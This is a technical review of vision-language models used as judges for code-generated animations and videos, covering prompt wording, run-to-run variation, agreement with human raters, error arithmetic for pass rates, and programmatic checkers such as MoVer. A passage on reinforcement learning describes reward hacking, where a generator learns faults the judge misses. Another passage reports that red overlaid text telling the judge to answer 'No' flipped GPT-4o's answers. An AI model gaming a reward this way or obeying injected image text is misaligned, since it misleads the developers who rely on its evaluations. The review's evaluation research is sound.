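| Judge | Whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate questions, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| VQAScore | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

All eight judges did worse with the negated wording, by 0.01 to 0.19. Larger size helped little, since InternVL3.5-38B lost nearly as much as the 8-billion-parameter version. Splitting the prompt into separate questions made an even bigger difference for most judges.

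The negated wording changes two things: it adds a word that the model may misread, and it turns the correct answer from "no" into "yes". A yes-biased judge would do worse for the second reason alone, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also covered only fairly small open models, so the largest commercial ones may do better. Either way, the prompt can ask "Did the square turn before the circle touched it?", and a program can count "no" as a pass.

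A useful way to check a judge is to ask it opposite questions about the same picture. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), which used visual illusions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of pairs. For example, it might say "no" both when asked whether two shapes were the same and when asked whether they were different. A developer can't rely on the verdict when this happens. Consistent answers are less conclusive, because some models changed their answer when the question was reversed but were wrong both times.

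*The Flip Test* (2026) avoids yes/no questions. Its judges see a list of possible outcomes and choose the one the video shows, with "unclear" as an option. They don't see the prompt that produced the video, and they are told to judge what is visible, not what should physically happen. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the same label as a person for 79% of 600 videos. In the running example, the options could be that the square starts turning before contact, at contact, after contact or never. This format removes both the hint in the question and the preference for "yes", although Park and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may still pick the most plausible option on the list.

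### Rewording without a change of meaning

Unlike negation, an ordinary paraphrase should not change the answer to a question. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) used a language model to reword questions about pictures. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Shifting the picture two pixels to the left also changed its answer to "no".

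On one set of questions, more than 60% of the model's answers stayed the same under every rewording, and a similar share stayed the same under every small change to the picture, such as a shift, crop or rotation. Only about half stayed the same under both. The risk from any single change is lower. On average, one change to the picture altered about 7% of answers, but 36% of pictures had at least one altered answer among the 27 changes.

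The instability is concentrated in certain pictures. If the 7% were spread evenly and independently, about 86% of pictures would have been affected. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that stable answers were much more likely to be correct, so a developer can ask the same question in several ways and send the cases with conflicting answers to a person. However, the study tested question answering on older models, so its rates don't apply directly to current judges.

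Text inside a picture can affect a verdict more than rewording the question does. When Rosenfeld and colleagues overlaid pictures with red text, such as an instruction to answer "No", GPT-4o changed at least one answer on 92% of the pictures. The word "correct" in a generated video could conceivably influence a model judging it in the same way.

Far fewer studies reword the instructions of a VLM acting as a judge. *OpenVAM* (2026) compared three prompts for a judge that scores written explanations about images: the default, one that punished unsupported claims more heavily, and one that tolerated differences in wording. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.88, so the effect was fairly small even though the prompts differed in emphasis. Many studies can't detect an effect because they use a single prompt throughout, as *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) does. How much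 a pure paraphrase affects judges of animation and video has not been established.

In research on text judges, *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge's verdicts also vary when the prompt is identical, so a study has to subtract that variation before attributing changes to the wording. If rewording changes 15% of verdicts but repeating the prompt changes 12%, the wording has contributed little. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), also on text judges, compared 50 prompts and found no feature, such as how the prompt describes the judge's role, that consistently made different models agree more. There seems to be no generally safe style of prompt.

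A text judge may also ignore wording that should matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion while leaving the graded answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but did so in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. A picture judge may likewise ignore a rule in its rubric that the square must not turn before contact. Testing it with the opposite rule would show whether it applies the rubric or just rewards what looks good.

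The answer scale has a subtler effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that text judges agreed with people best on a 0 to 5 scale and worst on a 0 to 10 scale, although the pattern varied between benchmarks. This doesn't justify using a 0 to 5 scale for animation, where a fact such as the direction of a turn is either right or wrong.

### The same prompt twice

Repeating an identical prompt usually changes averages little but can change individual verdicts a lot. Inbasekar and colleagues ran their whole evaluation twice, using Gemini's default settings, which include some randomness. The overall average was 4.10 in the first run and 4.11 in the second, and only the third and fourth generators swapped places in the ranking.

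The scores for a single video on one aspect differed by 0.44 points on average between the runs, even though each score was the mean of ten answers. The best and worst generators were only 0.50 points apart overall. Averaging over many videos keeps this noise from distorting a ranking of generators, but it doesn't help when choosing between two versions of one animation.

In *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model searched 350 videos for frames that showed a bug. Its overall score also barely changed over three runs, but for many videos it found the bug in one run and missed it in another.

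Pass/fail verdicts on video can be very unstable. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) repeated identical requests on 43 clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73% accuracy, and its best run was seven percentage points above its worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled between 16% and 37% of clips inconsistently across runs, depending on the set-up. The clips showed children's behaviour, which is harder to interpret than a moving circle, so verdicts on simple animation may change less often.

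Pairwise judgments of picture quality were steadier. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude's choices varied across three runs in 1% to 2% of trials. Gemini's varied in 2.5% of trials when it judged contrast and 10.5% when it judged overall preference. In *EduPanel* (2026), where models graded teaching videos, the Gemini judge was highly stable and the GPT judge was less so, especially on more subjective and visual criteria. The amount of variation depends on the model and the question, so a developer has to measure it for each task.

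Taking a majority vote over several runs helps only if the judge is usually right. If it has a 20% chance of error on a clip and its runs are independent, a vote of three lowers the chance of error to 10.4%. But if it misses the early turn 80% of the time, the same vote raises the chance of a miss to 89.6%. If the software picks the same eight frames each time and none shows the overlap, repeating the question provides no new evidence about when the square began to turn.

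## When do model judges agree with people, and what do their errors do to a score?

A model judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, even when its verdicts vary between runs and it misses about half the planted faults in single pictures. Several studies from 2026 found this level of agreement, mostly on questions about what a picture or scene contains.

### Where judges match people

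In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of pictures from 14 image generators. Three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same pictures. The researchers then compared each person, and the judge, with the average of two other people. These are the rank correlations:

| Criterion | Person with other people | Judge with people |
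|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of the content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Freedom from visual defects | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did slightly better than a person on every criterion except visual defects, such as unreadable text and warped edges. It was also too lenient about defects, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is a fairly small model from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

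Results for yes/no questions are similar. In *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five people answered 5,924 checklist questions about 800 pictures that combine elements from several reference images, and the majority answer counted as correct. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with the majority about 85% of the time, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B agreed 80% of the time. After correcting for chance, the best model's agreement with the majority was 0.64 (kappa), while the five people's agreement with each other was 0.88 on a similar scale.

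Video judges can also agree well with people. In *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs that simulate smoke, cloth, colliding balls and other physical systems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20 frames from each rendered video on four criteria, including whether the key events happened in the right order. On 231 videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human experts, while the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.62 with each other.

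That doesn't prove the judge is better than an expert. Only 40 of the videos had ratings from more than one expert, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The judge's score was also an average of five runs, which removes some of the noise that remains in one expert's score. Most importantly, the experts and the judge were given the same 20 frames. Both would miss an error that occurred between two frames, so the experiment can't show how well the judge would agree with someone who watched the whole video.

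A VLM judge was nearly as accurate as people on questions about cause and effect in *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Scored against an answer key, the judge got 88.4% right and people got 89.5%. *WMEval* studied interactive world models, which are video generators that respond to a user's controls, and ran the same actions in the game engine Unity for comparison. In one scene, a rolling ball topples an object and sets off a cascade. Many of the questions concern a short segment with one conspicuous event, which is much easier to see than a square that turns a fifth of a second early.

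### Where they fall behind

Judges did much worse on generated videos of robots. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, asked people to label 291 videos for physical faults in the robot's body, such as an arm that changes length. The best VLM judge matched the human labels 58.4% of the time. KIVA, a program that estimates the 3D positions of the robot's joints and checks for stretching and sudden jumps, matched them 73.5% of the time.

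Another 300 videos showed the same scene from several cameras, and people rated whether the views were consistent. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. A program that reconstructs the scene from all the views and checks whether they fit together reached 0.75.

The comparison with KIVA favours the program, because Le Thien and colleagues used human labels to set its pass mark separately for each type of robot. This tuning may explain part of the difference of 15 percentage points. The rank correlation of 0.33 doesn't depend on a pass mark, so it is stronger evidence that the judges had trouble with geometry.

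WorldSolver also used a program to check the recorded positions, velocities and forces in each simulation, which revealed similar failures. When Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5 simulated a cloth falling onto a sharp edge, their visual scores were fairly similar, but in Qwen's version the cloth passed through the obstacle and many of its small elements turned inside out. A simulation of a chain of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5 out of 100 for appearance but 73.7 for physics. The change in the balls' momentum didn't match the recorded forces, although the error could be in the force record rather than the motion.

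The program could also miss a failure. Jiang and colleagues describe a wind turbine that barely turned but still received a perfect physics score, because a nearly motionless rotor breaks none of the laws the program tested. The failure did show up in the visual score.

### Why both findings can hold

One reason is that VLMs recognize things better than they measure them. A judge can check whether a picture matches its prompt mostly by recognizing objects and styles, but to check whether a robot's arm has changed length, it has to measure the arm in several frames and allow for perspective.

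Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. ImagenWorld reports the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores separately for each generator. For text-to-image generation, it was 0.81 for Infinity but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, the best generator in the study. People gave Infinity's pictures an average score of 0.70 and GPT-Image-1's 0.91, and the scores for GPT-Image-1 had less than half the spread.

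Part of this drop is statistical. When all the pictures are almost equally good, a small rating error can put them in the wrong order, and the human raters also agreed less about GPT-Image-1. Still, a judge that agrees well with people across good and bad generators may help little in choosing between two outputs of the best one.

Ranking whole systems is easier than giving each one the right score. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade how well 126 videos from four generators and the Unity engine matched their prompts. Three people graded the same videos without knowing which system had made each one.

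| System | Judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.013 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.047 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | 0.110 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | 0.256 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | 0.227 |

The model judge's ranking of the five systems has a correlation of 0.90 with people's ranking. The rankings differ only in the order of LingBot-World and Project Genie, which the judge scored almost equally. But the judge gave HY-WorldPlay 0.778, while people gave it 0.522. With a pass mark of 0.7, all five systems would pass on the judge's scores, but only three would pass on people's scores.

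The judge also made the systems look more alike. Its scores cover a range of 0.185, while people's cover 0.399. Because its scores were too high, Hu and colleagues use them only to compare systems.

Even the ranking is less impressive than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. A random ordering of five systems would do at least as well about 4% of the time. People's scores also fall into two groups, with three systems at 0.78 or above and two near 0.5, so most pairs were easy to rank. And the test covered the scene's contents rather than its motion.

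### One judge's errors, counted

Measuring how a judge's errors affect a score requires counting wrong passes and wrong rejections separately. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports both counts for animations drawn by code.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote Python programs that animate physical scenarios, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then answered several questions about each video, for example whether the particle visibly slows down. A video passed only if every answer was "true". Two people graded the same 2,136 videos and settled their disagreements by discussion.

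| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 613 | 108 | 721 |
| Judge failed it | 152 | 1,263 | 1,415 |
| Total | 765 | 1,371 | 2,136 |

The 108 and the 152 are easy to swap by mistake, which would change the results below. Their order can be checked against a second judge in the study, which graded the same videos, so the number of videos that people passed must be the same for both judges. The second judge's counts, in the same order, are 266 and 162 in the top row and 499 and 1,209 in the bottom row. In this arrangement, people passed 613 + 152 = 765 videos in the first judge's counts and 266 + 499 = 765 in the second's. With the two kinds of error swapped, the totals would disagree, at 721 and 428.

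The judge agreed with people on 1,876 of the 2,136 videos, or 87.8%. It rejected about one in five correct animations (sensitivity 613/765, or 80.1%) and accepted about one in thirteen faulty ones (specificity 1,263/1,371, or 92.1%). Chance alone would produce 54.6% agreement, given how often the judge and the people each passed a video, so kappa is 0.73.

The judge's 87.8% measures its agreement with the final labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the 87% of videos on which the two people initially agreed with each other. Whenever they disagreed, the final label matched one of them, so on average each person matched the final labels about 93.5% of the time. Comparing the judge with that figure favours the people, who helped decide the labels, but it suggests that the judge had not quite reached their level.

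Wang and colleagues also sorted 252 of the judge's disagreements with people by cause. In 36% the judge confused one object with another, and in 35% it misjudged how something moved. In 19%, important motion took place outside the frame and the judge reported it as visible. If those 48 or so cases were all wrong passes, they would make up nearly half of the 108 wrong passes. Another 6% were mistakes about contact and 4% were mistakes about direction. Few of the questions may have depended on contact or direction, so these small shares don't show that the judge was good at either.

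### Reading the code instead of watching the video

The second judge was the same model, given the program's source code but no video. It agreed with people on 69.1% of the animations, only slightly more than the 64.2% that a judge would reach by failing every animation.

The judge that only read code had a specificity of 88.2%, but its sensitivity was only 34.8% and its kappa was 0.25. It wrongly rejected 499 animations and wrongly accepted 162, although Wang and colleagues argue that such judges tend to be too optimistic about the result. Some of the rejections may come from two questions that only this judge had to answer, which were whether the code would run and whether it would save a video.

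Having the source code is therefore not enough, because a language model still has to infer from it where the circle will be after two seconds. A deterministic check runs the program and reads the coordinates.

### From error rates to a pass rate

Let *p* be the true share of correct outputs, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge passes a share *s* of the correct outputs, which contributes *s·p* to its pass rate. The remaining 1 − *p* of the outputs are faulty, and the judge passes a share 1 − *c* of them. The pass rate it reports, *q*, is therefore

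q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

For the physics animations, this gives 0.801 × 0.358 + 0.079 × 0.642 = 0.338, which matches the judge's 721 passes out of 2,136. The judge misjudged 260 videos, but its pass rate of 33.8% was close to the true 35.8% because its wrong passes partly offset its wrong failures.

For two generators that face the same error rates, subtracting one equation from the other gives

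q₁ − q₂ = (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

The judge's errors multiply every true difference between generators by *s* + *c* − 1, where *s* is the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92, that factor is 0.72. A generator that is right 50% of the time gets a pass rate of 44.0%, and one that is right 30% of the time gets 29.6%, so a difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14.4.

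Other judges would shrink the difference much further. At the acceptance and rejection rates Zhang and colleagues measured in their grid world, the same 20-point difference would fall to about 12 points with Gemini 3 Flash, 5 with GPT-5.4 and less than 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would disappear with Qwen3-32B, which accepted every run.

A smaller difference is also harder to tell from chance. The number of outputs needed to detect it is roughly proportional to 1/(s + c − 1)², so compared with using an error-free judge, a developer needs about twice as many outputs when the factor is 0.72 and 16 times as many when it is 0.25.

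### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the first equation for *p* gives a correction:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

A reported pass rate of 29.6% becomes (0.296 − 0.08)/0.72, or 30%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Dividing by 0.72 enlarges random error as well as differences between pass rates. If the 29.6% comes from 200 outputs, the margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to about 9, even if *s* and *c* are known exactly.

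In practice they are not, and a judge's error rates can change from one generator to another. Wang and colleagues also graded a smaller model that they had trained to write the animations. The same judge passed 11.1% of its outputs, while people passed 15.8%. Even if every animation the judge passed was correct, it recognized at most 70% (11.1/15.8) of the correct ones, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-R1's animations.

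Correcting the smaller model's score with DeepSeek-R1's error rates makes it less accurate. Only 81.5% of the smaller model's outputs produced a playable video, and the rest fail automatically. The judge passed 13.6% of the playable videos, which gives an uncorrected score of 11.1% of all outputs. The formula lowers the pass rate for playable videos to 8.0% and the overall score to 6.5%, further from the human figure of 15.8%. A developer who wants to use the formula therefore needs people to grade a sample from each generator.

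### How a worse generator can win

If the judge's error rates are the same for both generators, the difference between their scores shrinks but their order stays the same. If the error rates differ, the order can reverse.

Suppose generator A gets the circle-and-square animation right 50% of the time. When it fails, the square disappears or the circle flies off the screen, and the judge catches 95% of these faults. Generator B gets the animation right 40% of the time. Its typical fault is a square that turns slightly early, and the judge catches 60% of those. The judge passes 80% of correct animations from either generator.

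- Generator A's pass rate is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 42.5%.
- Generator B's pass rate is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 56.0%.

The worse generator's pass rate is 13.5 percentage points higher. It would be higher whenever the judge caught fewer than 82.5% of that generator's faults. Grading more animations doesn't help, because the pass rates converge on the wrong values.

The same thing can happen with two versions of one generator. If the new version makes as many mistakes as the old one but they are harder for the judge to detect, its pass rate rises and it looks like an improvement to the developer.

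A judge's errors can vary widely between systems. In the scores from Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 overrated HY-WorldPlay by 0.256 but LingBot-World by only 0.047. The systems it overrated most were also the worst by a wide margin, so its ranking was still mostly correct. If the two systems had been closer in quality, errors this uneven would have put them in the wrong order.

### Several questions for each output

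Requiring an output to pass every question on a checklist changes how often correct outputs fail and how often faulty ones pass. Suppose the judge says "yes" to 95% of questions about requirements that are met, catches 60% of faults, and makes independent errors. A correct animation with four requirements passes with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. An animation that violates one of the four passes if the judge misses that fault and says "yes" to the other three questions, which has probability 0.40 × 0.95³, or 34%.

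| Questions | Correct animations passed | Animations with one fault passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 34% | 47 points |
| 8 | 66% | 28% | 38 points |
| 12 | 54% | 23% | 31 points |

The difference in the last column equals *s* + *c* − 1, so a longer checklist makes this judge worse at separating good generators from bad ones. The longer list is still useful if it includes requirements the shorter one left out, because the judge can't detect a fault that no question covers.

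A judge's errors are rarely independent. If it mistakes the circle for another object, it may get several answers wrong at once, and then fewer correct animations fail than the table predicts. Most scenarios in the physics study had six to ten questions. With eight independent questions, the judge would have to recognize about 97% of the true facts to reach its overall sensitivity of 80%.

This is also why agreement rates from different studies aren't comparable. The 85% that Zheng and colleagues report applies to single questions, while the 87.8% for physics animations applies to whole videos. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of questions and its errors are independent, it will agree with them on all four questions about an animation only 52% of the time. MDMR-Bench averages the answers instead of requiring all of them to be "yes", so this effect doesn't apply to its scores.

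A small test by Hu and colleagues shows how errors accumulate over a chain of events. They measured the judge's error by running it on Unity's own version of the rolling ball and the cascade. The judge answered every isolated question about causes correctly but confirmed the complete chain of events in only 13 of 15 runs.

### How many accepted outputs are wrong?

A developer who wants to publish one animation cares more about whether the accepted animation is correct than about the overall pass rate. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)/*q*. In the physics study, it was 108/721, or 15%.

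This share depends heavily on how often the generator succeeds. The table compares a judge like the one in that study with a weaker judge that passes 90% of correct outputs but catches only 40% of faulty ones.

| Truly correct outputs | Wrong among accepted, s = 0.80, c = 0.92 | Wrong among accepted, s = 0.90, c = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 9% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 86% |
| 2% | 83% | 97% |

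When only one output in ten is correct, nearly half of those the better judge accepts are faulty, even though it catches 92% of the faulty ones. Faulty outputs are so common that the judge accepts almost as many of them as it does correct ones.

Generating new versions until the judge accepts one doesn't change this. An accepted output is equally likely to be faulty on every attempt, so the first accepted animation is still wrong 47% of the time. Requiring a second judge with the same error rates to accept it too would lower the figure to 8% if the two judges' errors were independent. But judges that receive the same eight frames will tend to miss the same faults, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller. Having a person check 50 accepted outputs directly measures the share that are wrong.

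### Training a generator on a judge's verdicts

Judges' errors matter even more in reinforcement learning, where the generator changes in response to them. Wang and colleagues trained language models this way to write physics animations. For each scenario, the model writes eight programs. A program gets a reward of 1 if its video passes every question and 0 otherwise. The training method subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each one, divides the result by their standard deviation, and makes programs with positive results more likely.

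If one program out of eight passes, it gets a value of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A wrong pass gets the same value as a correct one, so if the judge passes a faulty animation and rejects a correct one from the same group, training makes the faulty one more likely and the correct one less likely. Random mistakes of this kind partly cancel over thousands of groups, but a fault that the judge misses every time does not. The model may learn to produce that fault because it is easier than being right, which researchers call reward hacking.

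The researchers took several precautions. Three VLMs voted on each video during training, and a fourth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, graded the final tests. Programs that failed to run got no reward, whatever a judge might have said. People also graded the results for the smaller of the two models, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Stage | Playable videos | Passed by the judge | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
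| Before training | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After learning from examples | 30.0% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% |

Reward hacking would raise the judge's pass rate but not the human pass rate. Here the human pass rate rose by more than the judge's, so the improvement was real.

But it may have little to do with how the judges assessed the motion. People passed 20% of the playable videos before reinforcement learning (6.1 out of 30.0) and 19% afterward (15.8 out of 81.5). Nearly all the gain came from producing more playable videos, and a program can check whether a video plays without a VLM. The trained model may also have produced playable videos for harder scenarios, which would hide some improvement in correctness.

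Results from the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, are better evidence that the visual reward helped. Wang and colleagues compared its versions only on cases where all of them produced a playable video, so an increase in playable videos can't explain a higher pass rate. The judge passed 23% of these videos before training, 24% after the model had learned from examples, and 44% after reinforcement learning.

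People and the judge agreed on 86.9% of the larger model's outputs after reinforcement learning, and the researchers found no clear evidence of reward hacking. But they don't report the human pass rate, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mostly outputs the judge wrongly passed, as hacking would produce. The case is therefore less certain than for the smaller model.

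The reward is a poor guide to progress. When the researchers trained a model on verdicts from a judge that read only the code, the reward also rose steadily and was at least as high as the visual reward, but the finished animations did worse in the final tests. Training with the visual reward was slower, averaging 579 seconds per step instead of 296.

Judges also affect training before reinforcement learning starts. The worked examples came from 12,556 DeepSeek-R1 programs whose videos had passed the visual questions. If 15% of those passes were wrong, the error rate in the sample that people graded, about 1,900 of the programs were faulty.

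The questions in this study are also coarse, such as whether a particle spirals upward. Training on exact timing would be a harder test. If none of the three voting judges receives a frame from the 0.2 seconds in which the square turns too early, they will probably all pass the animation, and the model will get full reward. Adding a fourth judge that samples frames the same way would not expose the mistake.

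## How can code check an animation or diagram that was itself made by code?

When a program draws a circle and a square, every position, angle and time exists as a number. A second program can look up where the circle is at 1.8 seconds and whether the square has begun to turn. Image resizing, patches and frame sampling don't make the answer less precise, because no model has to find the circle in a picture.

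The scene state also records which way the square turned, which a single frame can't show. It is still difficult to put the requirement into a form that a program can test.

### The vocabulary of MoVer

MoVer, by Ma and Agrawala, is a small language for writing such requirements. A requirement consists of true-or-false tests, called predicates, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The predicates follow psychological research on how people describe moving scenes. People tend to split a complicated movement into simple ones, and to describe places and times relative to other things rather than in coordinates and seconds.

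Seven predicates describe a single motion. The last two columns fill them in for the running example.

| Predicate | What it tests | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which object moves | The circle | The square |
| Type | Translation, rotation or scaling | Translation | Rotation |
| Direction | Which way it moves or turns | Right | Clockwise |
| Magnitude | How far it moves or turns, or how much it grows | – | 90 degrees |
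| Origin | The point around which it turns or grows | – | – |
| Duration | How long the motion lasts | – | – |
| Postcondition | What must hold in the motion's last frame | It touches the square's left side | – |

In logical notation, the circle's column becomes

∃m: agent(m, circle) ∧ type(m, translation) ∧ direction(m, right) ∧ post(m, left_border(circle, square)),

or "there is a motion *m* that the circle performs, that is a translation to the right, and that ends with the circle against the square's left side".

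MoVer takes its time relations from an algebra that James Allen published in 1983, which defines the 13 ways two time intervals can be related. The first can end before the second starts, end just as it starts, overlap its beginning, share its start but end sooner, fall inside it, or share its end but start later. Each of these six relations has a reverse, and the intervals can also be identical. Everyday words are less precise, so MoVer adds three broader relations. *While* covers the nine cases in which two motions share some time, *before* covers the two in which the first has ended by the time the second starts, and *after* covers the reverse of those two.

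The spatial relations apply the same idea to bounding boxes. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains an object, so it covers one horizontal and one vertical interval. With 13 possible relations in each direction, two boxes can be related in 13 × 13 = 169 ways. MoVer also groups these into ten broader relations, such as being above another object or touching its left side.

The complete check for the running example is the two columns in the table plus before(circle's motion, square's motion).

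### Tracing a square that turns too early

To run a check, MoVer reads each object's position, rotation and size in every frame and stores the motions in a matrix with one row per object and one column per frame. Suppose the faulty clip, which contains a circle and a square, lasts six seconds at 30 frames per second. Its matrix has two rows and 180 columns. The circle travels for the first two seconds, and the square turns from 1.8 to 2.8 seconds.

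1. "Translation" and "right" are both true in the circle's row from frame 1 to frame 60, so those frames are the candidate for the circle's motion.
2. In frame 60, the circle's right edge meets the square's left edge. The postcondition holds, and the circle's motion is valid.
3. "Rotation" and "clockwise" are both true in the square's row from frame 55 to frame 84, and the turn adds up to 90 degrees. The square's motion is valid too.
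4. The circle's motion occupies frames 1 to 60 and the square's occupies frames 55 to 84. They share six frames, so *while* is true and *before* is false.

MoVer's report therefore marks both motions as true and their order as false, so a programmer knows to change only the timing. Starting the turn at 2.0 seconds moves it to frames 61 to 90, and the whole check passes.

The report is harder to read when the first motion fails. If the circle stops five pixels short, its motion is invalid. The *before* check then fails too, even if the square waited correctly, because it has no valid first motion to compare. A programmer has to find the earliest failure and ignore the ones it caused.

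An example from Ma and Agrawala shows why the postcondition applies to a motion's last frame. The letter Y was supposed to slide up to the letter E, and then the letter S would do the same from the other side. The Y reached the E in frame 80 but kept moving until frame 120, so it would have passed a check that only tested whether the letters ever touched. After one correction, the Y stopped in the right place, but the Y and S moved at the same time. A second correction made them move one after the other.

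### Checks and corrections on 5,600 prompts

In the full system, GPT-4o reads the prompt and writes both the animation and the program that checks it. If the check fails, the report goes back to GPT-4o, which revises the animation. Ma and Agrawala tested the system on 5,600 prompts, each paired with a known correct checking program. They generated the prompts from templates with a language model's help.

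GPT-4o's checking program matched the correct one for 95.1% of the prompts, and for 90.9% of those that combined spatial and temporal relations. The match had to be exact, so some of the rest may have been equivalent programs written differently. Others were clearly wrong because GPT-4o sometimes swapped *before* and *after* or left out the size of a turn. It also turned "move the square to the right of the circle" into a requirement that the square move rightward, which would reject a correct animation in which the square arrives from further right.

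When the researchers supplied the correct checking programs, 58.8% of the first animations passed, and 93.6% passed after up to 50 corrections. Animations that needed correcting took 5.8 rounds on average. Most of the gain came from prompts that place one object relative to another. For single motions of this kind, 37.9% of first attempts passed, compared with 88.3% for single motions that didn't refer to another object. GPT-4o often failed to account for an object's width or height, but could usually fix this within a few rounds.

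The 93.6% success rate is a best case. The same program supplied the feedback and the final grade, and nobody reports having people grade the animations separately. In normal use, the system must also rely on checking programs written by GPT-4o. These didn't match the correct programs for 272 prompts, and the system reported success on 204 of those. Ma and Agrawala count all 204 as false reports, although some of the animations may have been right. If the remaining prompts succeed at the usual 93.6%, false reports would make up at most about 4% of the animations the system passes.

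Of those 204 animations, 134 passed only after corrections. The feedback had pushed them toward what the faulty program required, so a correction loop can make a specification error worse.

### Paths with a shape

MoVer has no predicate for a spiral or a figure eight. *Self-Consistency for LLM-Based Motion Trajectory Generation and Verification* (Ma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) checks such movements by comparing whole paths. A language model writes 19 animations for the same prompt, and software groups their paths by shape. The central path of the largest group becomes the reference. This assumes that the model gets the shape right more often than it makes any one mistake.

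A new path passes if it nearly coincides with the reference after some permitted change, such as shifting, turning or resizing. The distance between two paths is

d(t₁, t₂) = min over w of (1/n) Σ ‖w(t₁,ᵢ) − t₂,ᵢ‖²,

where *w* is a permitted change and *n* is the number of points compared, here 100. In words, the software finds the change that brings the paths closest together and averages the squared distances that remain.

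The permitted changes depend on the prompt. For example, "move in a circle" allows a circle of any size, but "a circle with a radius of 50 pixels" doesn't. The software infers which changes are permitted from how the 19 samples group together, using either a rule that tends to permit too few changes or one that tends to permit too many.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 2,240 paths, half of them correct. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judged the same paths from a still plot. The paper gives each method's precision, the share of accepted paths that were correct. Because half the paths were correct, the share of wrong paths a method rejected can be calculated from its precision and the share of correct paths it accepted.

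| Method | Precision | Correct paths accepted | Wrong paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.0% | 96.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 84.7% | 70% |
| Geometric method, strict rule | 85.8% | 66.1% | 89% |
| Geometric method, permissive rule | 80.5% | 89.0% | 78% |

GPT-4.1 accepted most of the wrong paths. The geometric method with the permissive rule judged both correct and wrong paths more accurately than GPT-5. The strict rule rejected a third of the correct paths.

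The comparison favours the geometric method, because the researchers labelled the paths with the same distance test, using the known correct shape as the reference. The experiment also doesn't test timing, since a still plot doesn't show it and the distance ignores it. The method depends on the language model's samples, so a correct spiral fails if most of the 19 spirals are wrong in the same way. Some words also have two correct shapes. "Heptagram" can mean either of two seven-pointed stars, and neither can be shifted, turned or stretched into the other.

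### Colliding labels in Manim

An animation whose motions are all correct can still be unreadable if a label covers an equation. *SGA* (Lopez, Hinojosa and Ghanem, 2026) checks Manim code for such overlaps. Its program, the Symbolic Geometric Agent, runs the code without rendering the video. It wraps every statement so that an error skips only that statement instead of ending the run. It then records each object's centre, width and height, along with the line of code that created it.

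For every pair of objects, SGA calculates how much their bounding boxes overlap:

overlap = max(0, Δx) × max(0, Δy).

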